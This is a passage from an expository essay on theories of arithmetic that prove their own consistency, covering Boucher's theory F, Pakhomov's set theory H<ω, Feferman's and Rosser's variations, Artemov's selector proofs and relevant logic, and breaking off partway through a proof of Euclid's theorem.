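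F can also express facts about proofs. Whether a number codes a proof depends only on numbers no larger than itself, so the definition does not require larger numbers to exist. Boucher codes each formula, and then the whole proof, using powers of successive primes as described earlier. A formula with l symbols has a code of at least 2^l.

The consistency proof uses the model {0}, in which 0 is a number and has no successor. Because 0 is the only object, there are only two properties, an empty one that nothing has and a full one that 0 has. Likewise, there are only two relations with any given number of places. F itself can carry out the following argument.

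1. Suppose a number p codes a proof of 0≠0 from F. Every number up to p then exists.
2. To find out whether a formula is true in {0}, interpret each property variable as either empty or full. This settles the simplest formulas. "x=y" and "x is a number" are always true, "y is the successor of x" is always false, "P has size x" is true if P is empty, and "x has P" is true if P is full.
3. Work out longer formulas from their parts. "For all things x, A" has the same truth value as A, because there is only one thing. "For all properties P, A" is true if A is true both when P is empty and when P is full.
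4. This calculation forms a tree that can branch at each "if" and at each quantifier over properties. For a formula with l symbols, the tree has fewer than 2^l nodes. The code of the formula is at least 2^l and at most p, so there are enough numbers to label the nodes, and F can define truth in {0} for every line of the proof.
5. Every axiom in the proof is true in {0}. F2, for example, holds if P is empty, since its size is then 0 and nothing has it, and it holds if P is full, since its size is then not 0 and something has it. The rules of inference lead from true formulas to true formulas, so by induction every line is true.
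6. The last line is 0≠0, which is false in {0}. So no number p codes such a proof.

In Willard's argument for IS(A), a contradiction would lead to another proof of 0=1 with a smaller code. In the argument for F, the code of a contradiction guarantees that there are enough numbers to construct a truth definition, which refutes the contradiction. F therefore needs no axiom about its own proofs.

The same argument also proves the consistency of some theories that look much stronger. One of these has an extra axiom: if a number is the size of P, and we add one more thing to P, the resulting property's size is also a number. F proves that adding this axiom is consistent, even if every formula may define a property. If we also assume that a number exists, the extended theory becomes full second-order Peano arithmetic. But F's proof is no evidence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because it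 uses a model whose only object is not a number, and the new axiom is true there only because it has nothing to apply to.

### Gödel consistency and real consistency

Boucher distinguishes *Gödel consistency*, which means that no number codes a proof of 0≠0, from *real consistency*, which means that there is no such proof at all. F proves its own Gödel consistency. Boucher points out that this may be the weaker claim, because a proof of a contradiction could exist without any number being large enough to code it.

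The consistency claim can be very weak, because no number in the model {0} codes a proof. The sentence "no number codes a proof of 0≠0 from T" is therefore true in {0} for every theory T, including inconsistent ones. It follows that F cannot prove any theory inconsistent, however short the proof of the contradiction. F also cannot prove that any sentence is provable, so it fails even the derivability condition D1. ISREF(A) avoids this problem because it has a constant for every ordinary number.

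To state real consistency, Boucher represents a formula as a sequence of symbols and a proof as a sequence of formulas. Second-order logic can treat these sequences as relations, so only individual symbols need numerical codes. If a proof of 0≠0 exists, then the numbers up to its length exist too, but exponentially larger numbers need not exist. Step 4 of the consistency proof may therefore fail, because a formula with l symbols can require a tree with more than l nodes.

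In versions of the manuscript from before December 2010, Boucher claimed that F also proves its real consistency. He has since withdrawn the claim, explaining that he had set too low a bound on the size of the tree, and now lists the question as open. The manuscript, including its account of F as a self-verifying theory, has not been refereed. The argument for Gödel consistency is short enough to check, though Boucher leaves some of the formalisation to the reader, such as the formula that defines the axioms of F.

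To avoid the problem, Boucher also proposes a related theory, N, which starts its numbers at 1 and allows only properties that at least one thing has. N has a model with one thing and one property, so a quantifier over properties no longer causes branching, and the tree for a formula has at most as many nodes as the formula has symbols. He concludes that N proves its own real consistency, and he claims that it is effectively as strong as F in arithmetic. His *A Natural First-Order System of Arithmetic Which Proves Its Own Consistency* (2011) makes the same two claims of consistency for a theory that does not use second-order logic.

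One way to strengthen F is to assume that particular numbers exist. F proves the Gödel consistency of the theory that adds the existence of 1 and 2 to F and limits relations to three places. That theory has a model with three things and 2²⁷ three-place relations, while any proof of 0≠0 would have a code above 2³². Boucher left open whether F can prove, as a single statement covering every n, that it is consistent to assume the numbers up to n exist.

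### Pakhomov's set theory

Pakhomov found a theory, H<ω, that proves its own Hilbert-style consistency even though it has an axiom for the existence of every particular finite number. It is a theory of sets. The underlying theory, H, describes the levels of the von Neumann hierarchy, which is the standard way of building sets in stages. Level V₀ is empty, and each later finite level consists of all the subsets of the level before it:

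- V₁ contains only the empty set, ∅.
- V₂ contains ∅ and {∅}.
- V₃ contains ∅, {∅}, {{∅}} and {∅, {∅}}.

The language of H has the membership relation and one function, V̄(x), whose value is the lowest level that contains all the elements of x. H has three kinds of axiom:

- *Extensionality.* Sets with the same elements are equal.
- *Separation.* For every set x and every formula, the elements of x that satisfy the formula form a set.
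- *The definition of V̄.* A set y is an element of V̄(x) exactly when y is a subset of V̄(z) for some element z of x.

For example, the third axiom makes V̄(∅) empty because ∅ has no elements. V̄({∅}) consists of the subsets of V̄(∅), so it is {∅}, or V₁. V̄({{∅}}) consists of the subsets of V₁, so it is V₂.

None of these axioms forces ever-larger sets to exist. Separation only produces subsets of existing sets, and V̄(x) appears no higher in the hierarchy than x does. H has no axiom that any two sets form a pair, or that every set has a power set (the set of all its subsets). Each level from V₁ up, finite or infinite, is therefore a model of H. If the separation axiom ranges over all collections of sets, not just those a formula defines, every model has the same structure as one of these levels.

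Each finite number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 0=∅, 1={0}, 2={0,1} and 3={0,1,2}. H<ω is H together with the axioms "0 exists", "1 exists", "2 exists", and so on. Like ISREF(A), it cannot prove the Successor Axiom, because the axioms used in any one proof all hold in some finite level.

H can define addition, multiplication and exponentiation as relations on these numbers. It also proves a form of induction, which states that if a set has a property whenever all its elements do, then every set has that property. H has no axiom for this, and the proof relies on the function V̄. The proof is easiest in *higher-order H*, an extension with variables for classes of sets, classes of classes, and so on. A class is *progressive* if it contains every set whose elements all belong to it. Let W be the class of sets that belong to every progressive class. W is itself progressive, and the goal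 is to prove that it contains every set.

1. Suppose some sets lie outside W. Let A be the class of sets that belong to V̄(y) for every y outside W.
2. A is progressive. Suppose all the elements of x are in A, and take any y outside W. Since W is progressive, some element z of y is also outside W. All the elements of x are then in V̄(z), so x is in V̄(y) by the definition of V̄.
3. W is therefore part of A, and A is part of V̄(y) for any y outside W. By separation, W is a set.
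4. Since W is progressive and contains all its own elements, W belongs to W.
5. But the class of sets that are not elements of themselves is also progressive, so everything in W belongs to it. W is thus not an element of itself, which contradicts step 4.

Steps 4 and 5 use the reasoning of Russell's paradox to prove a theorem. First-order H cannot quantify over all progressive classes, so Pakhomov instead defines W by a formula. The rest of the argument is similar.

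### How a finite level refutes a contradiction

The whole of H<ω has no finite model, because it requires infinitely many different numbers. Each finite part of it does have one. If n is the largest number whose existence that part asserts, the level V_(n+1) is a model. A set with k elements has 2^k subsets, so the sizes of the levels grow very quickly:

| Level | Sets in it | Greatest number in it |
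|---|---|---|
| V₀ | 0 | none |
| V₁ | 1 | 0 |
| V₂ | 2 | 1 |
| V₃ | 4 | 2 |
| V₄ | 16 | 3 |
| V₅ | 65,536 | 4 |

The next level, V₆, has 2^65,536 sets, a number with 19,729 digits. If t(n) is the size of V_n, then t(0)=0 and t(n+1)=2^t(n). This function is a form of superexponentiation.

Suppose that a number p codes a proof of a contradiction from H<ω. Let n be the largest number such that the proof uses the axiom "n exists". A formula stating that n exists contains the corresponding formulas for all smaller numbers, so its length grows with n, and under any reasonable coding p is at least 2n. In H, the number p is a set, and the axiom for V̄ guarantees that the level V̄(p) exists. This level has t(p) elements and is much larger than V_(n+1), so the model that refutes the proof lies within a set that must exist if p does.

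Pakhomov says that this idea could be turned into a direct proof, but he takes a route through elementary arithmetic, EA. Since EA is a theory of numbers, he first has to code sets as numbers. He uses Wilhelm Ackermann's code, in which the set with code j belongs to the set with code m exactly when the 2^j digit of m in binary is 1. The code of ∅ is 0. The number 11 is 1011 in binary, so it codes the set whose elements have the codes 0, 1 and 3. These elements are ∅, {∅} and {∅, {∅}}, the sets that represent the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so 11 is the code of the set that represents 3. V₄ consists of the sets with codes 0 to 15, and in general V_n consists of the sets with codes below t(n).

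EA proves that exponentiation is total, but not that t is total. The numbers x for which t(x) exists form a definable cut, which Pakhomov calls the *superexponential cut*. The main step is a proof in EA that no number in the cut codes a proof of a contradiction from higher-order H<ω. For proofs that use only variables for sets, it runs like this:

1. Suppose that p is in the cut and codes such a proof, and let n be the largest number whose existence axiom the proof uses.
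2. Since p is in the cut and is at least 2n, t(n+1) exists, and EA can use the numbers below it as the level V_(n+1). (The case n=0 needs only V₁.)
3. All the axioms used in the proof are true in this level.
4. Since exponentiation is total, a bounded formula can express truth in the level. EA has induction for bounded formulas, so it can prove one line at a time that every line of the proof is true there.
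5. The last line is "some set is not equal to itself", which is false in every model. So p does not code such a proof.

If the proof also uses variables for classes, classes of classes and so on, the model needs one more level for each kind of variable. The number of kinds is again at most half of p, so there is still enough room whenever p is in the cut.

### From elementary arithmetic back to H

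The result in EA covers only numbers in the superexponential cut, but higher-order H has only such numbers, because the set V̄(p) exists for every number p in it. Pakhomov makes this precise with a conservation result. Let φ be a Π1 sentence in a language with relations rather than functions for successor, addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Then higher-order H proves φ if and only if EA proves that φ holds when its quantifiers range over the superexponential cut.

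For the left-to-right direction, suppose there is a proof of φ in higher-order H. Given any numbers in the cut, EA can build a finite level that contains them and add as many power sets above it as the proof has kinds of variable. Every line of the proof is true in this finite structure, so φ holds for those numbers.

The consistency proof needs only the other direction. Suppose higher-order H does not prove φ. Then it has a model in which φ fails for some particular numbers. We keep only the part of the model up to a level that contains these numbers. We then treat the classes of the remaining sets as new sets, then the classes of those classes, and so on without end. Every set in the resulting universe has a power set. This universe is a model of EAset, a set theory equivalent to EA through Ackermann's code, and φ still fails in it for the same numbers. The numbers that exist as sets in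 EAset correspond exactly to the numbers of EA in the superexponential cut. So EA does not prove φ for the numbers in the cut.

Since EA proves the consistency sentence for the cut, higher-order H proves it for all numbers. The proof does not use the axioms "1 exists", "2 exists" and so on, so the weaker theory H proves the consistency of the stronger theory H<ω.

First-order H requires more work. If there is a greatest number, the sets near the top may lack pairs or Cartesian products, because these would belong to levels that do not exist. In higher-order H a class can serve as the missing product, but first-order H has no variables for classes. The conservation result therefore yields φ only for numbers that lie at least some fixed distance k below the top. Pakhomov closes the gap by representing a number as the sum of two smaller ones:

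- If the number 2k does not exist, there are fewer than 2k+1 numbers, and H can verify φ directly in each of the finitely many possible cases.
- If 2k does exist, every number is the sum of two numbers that are each at least k below the top. A claim about all numbers then becomes a claim about pairs of these lower numbers, to which the conservation result applies.

This requires EA to prove the consistency sentence for a slightly larger cut, which contains every number whose half, rounded down, is in the superexponential cut. Pakhomov states that an easy adaptation of the argument for higher-order H<ω does this. He gives the higher-order proof in detail but only sketches the proof for first-order H<ω.

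Pudlák's theorem does not apply to H<ω because H<ω does not interpret Q. Q has only seven axioms, so an interpretation would need only finitely many axioms of H<ω. Those axioms of H<ω have a finite model, so Q would have one too, but Q has no finite model. H<ω does interpret the weaker theory R. Albert Visser noticed that R also interprets H<ω, which follows from his earlier theorem that R interprets every axiomatisable theory whose finite parts all have finite models.

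Two theories that interpret each other need not prove the same things about themselves. Pakhomov does not expect R to prove its own consistency under any natural coding, because R is too weak to prove the necessary general statements. H<ω can prove them because separation and V̄ give it induction over all sets.

### Is H<ω a natural theory?

Pakhomov's main claim for H<ω is that it is more natural than Willard's theories, some of whose axioms come from the diagonal lemma. The axioms of H<ω do not refer to proofs, codes or the theory itself. H describes the levels of the set hierarchy without specifying how many there are, and someone with no interest in consistency could have written it down. The consistency sentence also has a standard form, and the theorem holds for any coding that meets a few mild conditions, mainly that the code of a proof is at least twice as long as each formula in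 it.

This last point also answers much of Boucher's worry about Gödel consistency. F needs codes exponentially larger than formulas, because the code itself has to supply enough numbers for the truth definition. In H<ω the function V̄ supplies the room, so the proof works with much smaller codes. H<ω also has axioms for particular numbers. If a theory T is inconsistent, some ordinary number codes a proof of a contradiction from T, and H<ω proves that this number exists and codes the proof. H<ω can therefore prove that an inconsistent theory is inconsistent, unlike F. It satisfies D1 for the same reason, and since it has the diagonal lemma through R, it must violate D2 or D3.

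The function V̄ and the list of number axioms are harder to defend as natural. Ordinary set theory defines the levels from other axioms, but H has to take V̄ as a basic notion, and without it the existence of a number would not guarantee a large enough level. Anyone who accepts all the number axioms has already accepted infinitely many numbers. Boucher leaves out the Successor Axiom because we may have no grounds for believing that numbers continue forever, but that reason does not support a theory with a separate axiom for the existence of each number.

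If a natural theory is one without a self-referring axiom, F also qualifies, and Boucher described it more than a decade earlier. Pakhomov compares his theory only with Willard's and does not cite Boucher. F is simpler to describe, because it is a standard theory with one axiom deleted, but it cannot prove even that the number 1 exists. H<ω seems the better example overall because its consistency sentence is informative about actual proofs, although probably no one would have adopted exactly these axioms for another purpose.

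### What the proof adds when the models are so simple

H<ω is clearly consistent, because any contradiction would follow from finitely many axioms, and these are all true in a finite level. For a proof that uses no number above 3, a person could check the axioms in a model with 16 sets.

However, the check is easy only in principle. In a finite model, every collection of elements of a set is definable, so the separation axiom makes every such collection a set, and the only finite models of H are the finite levels themselves. Any finite model of a part of H<ω that includes "5 exists" therefore has at least 2^65,536 sets, too many to list. To show that all the finite parts are consistent, we need a general argument about levels that we cannot inspect.

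From outside the theory, that argument relies on the strong assumption that t is total. EA alone rules out contradictions only in the superexponential cut. Adding the axiom that t is total makes the cut contain every number, so the same proof rules out all contradictions. H doesn't need this axiom, because "no number codes a contradiction" covers only the numbers in its own universe, and the existence of each one already guarantees a large enough level. A sceptic who doubts that t(n) exists for every n could therefore follow the proof inside H, but would have no reason to think that H describes all the proofs people could write down.

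The sceptic would also have to trust separation and V̄, which the proof uses and whose consistency is in question. No self-verifying theory avoids this circularity. Still, we can check each step of Pakhomov's proof from the axioms of H to the conclusion, and none of those axioms contains the conclusion. In ISREF(PA), by contrast, the conclusion follows in a few lines from axioms that Willard chose for the purpose.

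In return, ISREF(PA) proves the consistency of PA, which is a much stronger result. The consistency of H<ω rests on finite models, and by the conservation result, its higher-order version can prove nothing about numbers beyond what EA can prove on the superexponential cut.

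## Consistency proofs that change the statement, the list of axioms or the logic

The theories described so far give up some arithmetic to prove a consistency sentence of the ordinary form. Logicians have also looked for consistency proofs that can be carried out in PA or a stronger theory, with no arithmetic given up. By Gödel's theorem PA does not prove Con(PA), so these proofs have to establish something else. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) lists three choices on which the second incompleteness theorem depends: the provability predicate, the formula that expresses consistency, and the coding. Changing one of them, or changing the logic, can produce a provable sentence that looks like Con(PA).

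### Consistency inside a definable cut

One way to weaken the consistency statement is to claim only that no number in some definable cut codes a proof of 0=1. Pudlák's theorem rules out proving even this weaker statement for Hilbert-style proofs in theories that contain Q, but not for proofs that do not reuse lemmas. Kreisel and Gaisi Takeuti gave a consistency proof of this kind for a logic without the cut rule, and Nelson and Pudlák gave such proofs for Q and stronger theories. Willard lists both approaches as alternatives to his own self-referring axioms.

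To see how this can work, take a theory T that contains Q, has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences.

1. Every formula in a tableau proof is a piece of an axiom or of the sentence at the root, with terms in place of variables. Since T has finitely many axioms, there is a fixed limit on how complex these pieces can be.
2. T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to that limit.
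3. Let K(x) state that every tableau for 0=1 has a branch on which all sentences down to depth x are true, for some choice of values for the parameters. K(0) holds because the root, 0≠1, is true. K passes from x to x+1 because the axioms of T are true and each rule leads from true sentences to at least one true continuation.
4. T may lack induction for K, but it can shorten K to a cut J. A tableau with its code in J also has its depth in J, so one of its branches contains only true sentences. But every branch of a tableau proof contains a contradiction, so no number in J codes a tableau proof of 0=1.

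(The full argument also restricts the codes of the tableaux to a suitable cut, so that T can handle their syntax.)

A version of the argument works even when T is very strong, such as Gödel-Bernays set theory, which has finitely many axioms and proves the same theorems about sets as the standard theory ZF. It does not work for PA, whose induction axioms can be arbitrarily complex. PA also proves that each of its cuts contains every number, so for PA a claim about a cut is no weaker than a claim about all numbers.

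Willard's IS(A) proves its tableau consistency for all numbers but cannot have total multiplication. T keeps total multiplication, but its consistency statement covers only the numbers in J. This restriction seems small because J contains every particular number, and so the code of every proof that anyone could write down. The argument would not reassure someone who doubted T, because step 3 derives the truth of T's axioms from those same axioms, and T would prove this even if they were inconsistent.

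### Feferman's description of the axioms

The argument above would cover PA if PA had only finitely many axioms. Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA does prove the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. PA can prove that any contradiction from finitely many axioms has a tableau proof, and a single truth definition covers all the formulas in that proof. Since PA has full induction, the argument applies to every number.

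In *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, Feferman (1960) used this fact to construct a consistency sentence that PA can prove. Let PAₓ consist of the axioms of PA with codes up to x. The usual list of axioms contains x if x codes an axiom of PA. Feferman's list also requires that PAₓ be consistent. Let Con\*(PA) state that no proof from Feferman's list ends in 0=1. PA proves Con\*(PA) as follows.

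1. Suppose some proof leads from sentences on the list to 0=1. It uses at least one of them, since PA can prove that logic alone does not yield 0=1. Let m be the largest code of a sentence it uses.
2. Since m is on the list, PAₘ is consistent.
3. All the axioms in the proof have codes up to m, so they belong to PAₘ, and PAₘ proves 0=1. This contradicts step 2.

If PA is consistent, so is each of its parts, so Feferman's list contains exactly the axioms of PA. Con\*(PA) and Con(PA) are then about the same axioms and proofs, but PA proves only Con\*(PA).

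Feferman's version of the second incompleteness theorem requires a Σ1 description of the axioms. The description of his list is not Σ1, because its extra condition, "PAₓ is consistent", is a Π1 claim about all proofs. The new provability predicate still satisfies D1, since PA proves the extra condition for each particular axiom, and D2, since any two proofs from the list can be joined. The predicate must therefore violate D3. If a number codes a proof from the list, PA need not be able to prove that the sentences used are on the list.

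Con\*(PA) gives a doubter no information about PA. The three steps use no property of the axioms of PA, so we could start from any other list, even one that includes 0=1, and PA would prove the corresponding sentence. If the list is inconsistent, Feferman's condition removes every axiom from the first inconsistency onwards. The doubter wants to know whether it removes any axioms from PA, and PA can prove that it removes none only if PA proves Con(PA). Feferman recalls in *My route to arithmetization* that he used the construction to show that PA interprets PA plus ¬Con(PA).

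A description of axioms can hide a great deal of information. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) treats another of his results. The construction starts from PA and repeatedly adds a reflection principle for the theory reached so far, following an infinite ordering defined by a formula. For every true sentence of arithmetic, some such ordering leads to a theory that proves it. PA can verify that the formula defines a linear order, but choosing the right formula may require knowing that the sentence is true.

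Pakhomov reports an example by Karl-Georg Niebergall whose description looks more natural. Let U be PA plus the uniform reflection principle for PA, which extends "if PA proves φ, then φ" to formulas about arbitrary numbers. Let V be PA plus all true Π1 sentences. Niebergall's theory consists of the sentences that both U and V prove.

- U proves that V is consistent. If V were inconsistent, PA would refute some true Π1 sentence, and the reflection principle excludes this.
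- V proves that U is consistent, because Con(U) is a true Π1 sentence and is therefore an axiom of V.
- Niebergall's theory is inconsistent only if U and V both are. So U and V each prove that it is consistent, and therefore it proves this too.

Gödel's theorem does not apply to this theory, because its theorems depend on which Π1 sentences are true, and no algorithm can list them. Someone who doubted PA would have even more reason to doubt U, which assumes that the theorems of PA are true. V has Con(U) as an axiom only because Con(U) is true. By contrast, the axioms of H<ω and of Willard's theories can be checked mechanically.

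### Which sentences express consistency?

Feferman's example changes the list of axioms, whereas J. Barkley Rosser had earlier changed the definition of a proof. In Rosser's sense, a number p codes a proof of A only if it does so in the ordinary sense and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. If PA is consistent, the same sentences are provable under both definitions. But PA can prove that 0=1 has no proof in Rosser's sense. Some number k codes a proof of 0≠1, and PA can prove that no number up to k codes a proof of 0=1. Any number larger than k fails Rosser's condition, because k is smaller and codes a proof of 0≠1.

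There are several ways to state consistency, even for a fixed provability predicate. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2025) compares some of them, including "0=1 is not provable" and "no formula is provable together with its negation". PA proves these two equivalent for the standard predicate. With one version of Rosser's predicate, however, PA proves that 0=1 is unprovable but does not prove, for every formula φ, that φ and ¬φ are not both provable.

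Kurahashi also weakens the conditions under which "0=1 is not provable" cannot be proved. D3 is still required, but two weaker principles can replace D2. The first is that if T proves two sentences equivalent, it also proves that one is provable exactly when the other is. The second is that if A and B are provable, so is "A and B". PA proves Rosser's form of consistency, so a Rosser predicate must violate D3 or one of these principles.

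The derivability conditions do not guarantee that a formula expresses provability. Visser notes that the formula x=x satisfies all three, because it is true of the code of every sentence. The "consistency sentence" built from it states that the code of 0=1 is not equal to itself. A consistent theory cannot prove this sentence because it is logically false, not because it expresses consistency.

*Goedel's Second Revisited*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, proposes a different test. A genuine consistency statement for a theory T should be strong enough on its own to interpret T, because a description of a consistent theory can be turned into a model of it. No consistent extension of PA can be interpreted in any one of its arithmetical consequences, so no such theory proves a sentence that passes the test. Con\*(PA) fails the test because PA proves it. The test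 does not require deciding which formulas describe proofs correctly, but it assumes that a single sentence ought to express consistency.

### Artemov's proof for each number separately

Sergei Artemov rejects that assumption. He has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA proves its own consistency if we state consistency as a schema. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0=1 from PA". Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, identifies the consistency of PA with the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by direct checking. Artemov asks for a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

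- a computable function s, the selector, which takes each number n to the code of a PA-proof of C(n);
- a proof in PA that s does this for every n.

He takes this format from Hilbert, who wanted an operation on formal derivations together with a proof that the operation always succeeds.

A simple case came from a question Moshe Vardi asked Artemov in 2021. Let PA^ω be the union of the theories reached from PA by adding consistency sentences one after another. Any derivation D in PA^ω is already a derivation in one of these theories. The next theory has the consistency of that one as an axiom, so PA^ω proves that D does not end in 0=1. PA can verify that this method works for every D. Yet PA^ω does not prove its own consistency sentence, by Gödel's theorem.

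For PA itself the selector uses truth definitions. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, describes it in this way for a given derivation D:

1. Compute a number n that limits the complexity of the formulas in D.
2. Write down a truth definition for formulas of that complexity.
3. Prove in PA that every line of D is true by this definition, because the axioms in D are true and the rules preserve truth.
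4. Prove in PA that 0=1 is not true by this definition, and conclude that 0=1 is not a line of D.

No single truth definition covers all derivations, but a truth definition of limited complexity is enough for each one. PA proves that the method always produces a correct PA-proof. It therefore proves "for every x, PA proves C(x)", while Con(PA) is "for every x, C(x)". To derive Con(PA) from what it has proved, PA would need a reflection principle that it lacks.

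*Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) shows that if all the proofs a selector produces use axioms from one finite part W of PA, then PA can prove the general statement, because it can prove that W is reliable. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so no selector for consistency can use axioms from only one finite part. Artemov's selector needs induction axioms of ever greater complexity as the derivations become more complex.

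Artemov's best argument for selector proofs is that mathematicians already use them. Textbooks say that PA proves complete induction, the principle that if a formula holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. This is also a schema, with one sentence for each formula, and the textbook proof is a method for deriving any instance. Artemov says that concluding from the unprovability of Con(PA) that consistency is unprovable is a "strengthening fallacy", since Con(PA) is stronger in PA than the consistency schema. The quantifier in Con(PA) ranges over all the elements of any model of PA, including nonstandard numbers, which are larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. In a model where Con(PA) fails, only a nonstandard number can code a proof of 0=1, and no actual derivation corresponds to it.

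I think the comparison with complete induction leaves out an important difference. The selector establishes that each instance of complete induction is a theorem of PA, which is what we want to know in that case. For consistency, we want to know that each instance is true. If PA is inconsistent, every C(n) is still a theorem, but one of them is false.

A much simpler selector shows the problem. It checks whether a given x codes a proof of 0=1. If x does not, the selector writes out the check as a PA-proof of C(x). If x does, the selector extends that proof to a proof of C(x), since a contradiction implies everything. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner 2026) proves that this works for every axiomatisable theory that contains EA, without assuming that the theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory therefore also has a selector proof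 of its consistency schema.

Artemov himself calls the result of this simple selector a "fake proof". He requires the selector to formalise an informal mathematical argument that the derivation does not contain 0=1. He answers the objection that this brings in an informal judgment by arguing that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs one, since we have to judge that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's sentence does not. Grobner makes the requirement more definite. His selector finds the finite set of axioms used in a derivation, then uses a proof that this set is consistent. It works for PA, ZF and many of their extensions. The distinction between a genuine selector and a fake one is still not sharp. In Artemov's detailed construction of 2024, the selector proves the lines of D by repeating D, so if D contained 0=1, the selector's proof would contain it too.

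Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly how much a selector proof establishes when P(x) is a property that a computation can check. PA has a selector proof of the series P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on exactly when PA proves

Con(PA) → for all x, P(x).

In one direction, suppose that PA proves every P(x) and is consistent. Then every P(x) is true, since PA would refute a false one. In the other direction, suppose that Con(PA) implies "for all x, P(x)". If P(x) is true, PA proves it by computation. If P(x) is false, PA is inconsistent and so proves P(x). All of this reasoning works inside PA, and even inside EA.

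When P is C, the displayed statement becomes Con(PA) → Con(PA). A selector proof of the consistency schema therefore establishes no more than this tautology, unless the informal argument behind it adds something. In 2019, Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus Con(PA). The same result explains why. Such a proof would require PA to prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), which it cannot do by Gödel's theorem. There are selector proofs of consistency for some theories stronger than PA, and logicians have used them to prove that those theories are consistent if PA is.

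Someone who doubts PA but accepts EA can verify that PA proves every C(n), but this gives them no reason to believe the sentences C(n), because an inconsistent PA would prove them too. Artemov replies that the informal argument should convince us, and that formalising it only shows that it uses no assumptions beyond those of PA. But the informal argument relies on induction for formulas of unlimited complexity, which many doubters of PA would question. Artemov grants in the 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the theory.

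Willard considers Artemov's result compatible with his own, because neither is a full exception to Gödel's theorem. Artemov's approach keeps all of PA's arithmetic but replaces one consistency theorem with infinitely many. ISREF(PA) proves the one general sentence but cannot prove that every number has a successor. Santos, Sieg and Kahle proposed another alternative in 2024. Artemov describes it as an approach to consistency for particular numbers that uses special descriptions of the axioms instead of selectors.

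### Relevant arithmetic and logic without contraction

In a *relevant* logic, an implication requires some connection between its two sides, so a contradiction does not imply every sentence the way it does in classical logic. Robert Meyer's theory of arithmetic, R♯, combines such a logic with the usual Peano axioms. Meyer claims in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that R♯ can prove its own consistency by elementary reasoning, and that this "repeals" Gödel's second theorem.

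A model with two numbers and three truth values is enough to show that R♯ does not prove 0=1. The numbers are 0 and 1, with 1+1=0, so all that matters is whether a number is odd or even. The truth values are "true", "false" and "both". An equation has the value "both" if its two sides are equal in this arithmetic, and "false" otherwise. The negation of "both" is "both", and a sentence is acceptable if its value is "true" or "both".

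The axiom that 0 is not a successor passes this test. The successor of 1 is 0, so "1+1=0" and its negation have the value "both", which is acceptable. With a suitable table for "if", the other axioms are acceptable too, and the rules lead only from acceptable sentences to acceptable ones. But 0=1 has the value "false", which is not acceptable, so R♯ does not prove it. Meyer regards his own proof as elementary.

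This could reassure a doubter, because the model has only two elements and the doubter can check it without trusting R♯. But it excludes only proofs of 0=1. Both 0=2 and 0≠2 hold in the model, so it does not show that R♯ never proves both a sentence and its negation. Nor does it show that PA is consistent. Meyer states that PA is a subsystem of R♯ under a simple translation, and that PA can formalise his consistency proof. If PA could also verify that this translation, or any other, turns a PA-proof of 0=1 into an R♯-proof of 0=1, then PA would prove Con(PA), which it cannot do if it is consistent.

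Lev Beklemishev and Daniyar Shamkanov changed a different part of the logic. *Contraction* is the rule that leads from "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B". It allows a proof to use an assumption twice but count it only once. Gödel's argument needs this rule to derive □G → □(0=1), because the derivability conditions first give

□G → (□G → □(0=1)),

and only contraction removes the second □G. Without it, the assumption ¬□(0=1) no longer yields ¬□G, so the proof does not reach a contradiction.

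Pakhomov reports that Beklemishev and Shamkanov found a system without contraction, the rule that lets a proof use an assumption more than once, in which their abstract version of the second incompleteness theorem fails. Willard's theories keep classical logic and block the same step in the theorem's proof because they lack room for longer proofs. The system without contraction shows that changing the logic can also avoid the theorem, but it offers no reassurance about PA, whose logic includes contraction.

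## How much ordinary mathematics these theories keep

A theory that leaves open whether every number has a successor can still contain a good deal of number theory. Boucher's theory F, which is second-order Peano arithmetic without the Successor Axiom, *develops* its theorems by proving each one from the axioms. Willard's theories *import* most of theirs through a schema that adds conclusions proved in a stronger theory, such as PA. Either way, a theorem usually has to be reworded so that it doesn't imply that large numbers exist.

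### Sums and products that may not exist

In F, x+y=z means that x things and y other things make z things. The usual commutative law, x+y=y+x, implies that the sum exists, so F cannot prove it. In the model {0,…,5}, for example, 3+4 has no value. Boucher instead proves that if x+y=z, then y+x=z. The proof is short, because the x things together with the y things are the same things in either order.

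Many of his proofs depend on the principle that if some things have a number as their size, so does any selection from them. A theorem therefore usually needs to assume only that the largest number it mentions exists. For instance, F proves that if a≤x, b≤y and x+y exists, then a+b exists and is at most x+y.

Multiplication by zero breaks this pattern, because a product with zero is small even when other products in the same equation are large. In {0,…,5}, (0×3)×4 is 0, but 0×(3×4) has no value because 3×4 has none. Boucher therefore proves the associative law for a nonzero first factor and treats zero separately. Powers of 1 cause a similar problem, since 1⁵×1 is 1 but 1⁶ has no value because 6 is not in the set.

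F proves even 2+2=4 only on the condition that 4 exists. To prove the equation outright, we have to add an axiom that the numbers up to 4 exist. ISREF(A) and H<ω do not need the condition, because they already assume that each particular number exists.

### The infinity of primes

Euclid's theorem states that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. This is false in {0,…,5}, where the only primes are 2, 3 and 5 and none is larger than 5. F can prove a different version: if n and n!+1 exist, there is a prime larger than n and no larger than n!+1. (Here n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n.) For small n this gives:

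- n=1: n!+1 is 2, which is prime.
- n=2: n!+1 is 3, which is prime.
- n=3: n!+1 is 7, and both 5 and 7 are primes in the range.
- n=4: n!+1 is 25, which is not prime, but its factor 5 is.
- n=5: n!+1 is 121, which is 11×11, and 11 is in the range.

The proof is Euclid's own:

1. Suppose n!+1 exists. It is greater than 1, so it has a smallest divisor greater than 1. Call this divisor p. It is prime, since any smaller divisor of p above 1 would also divide n!+1.
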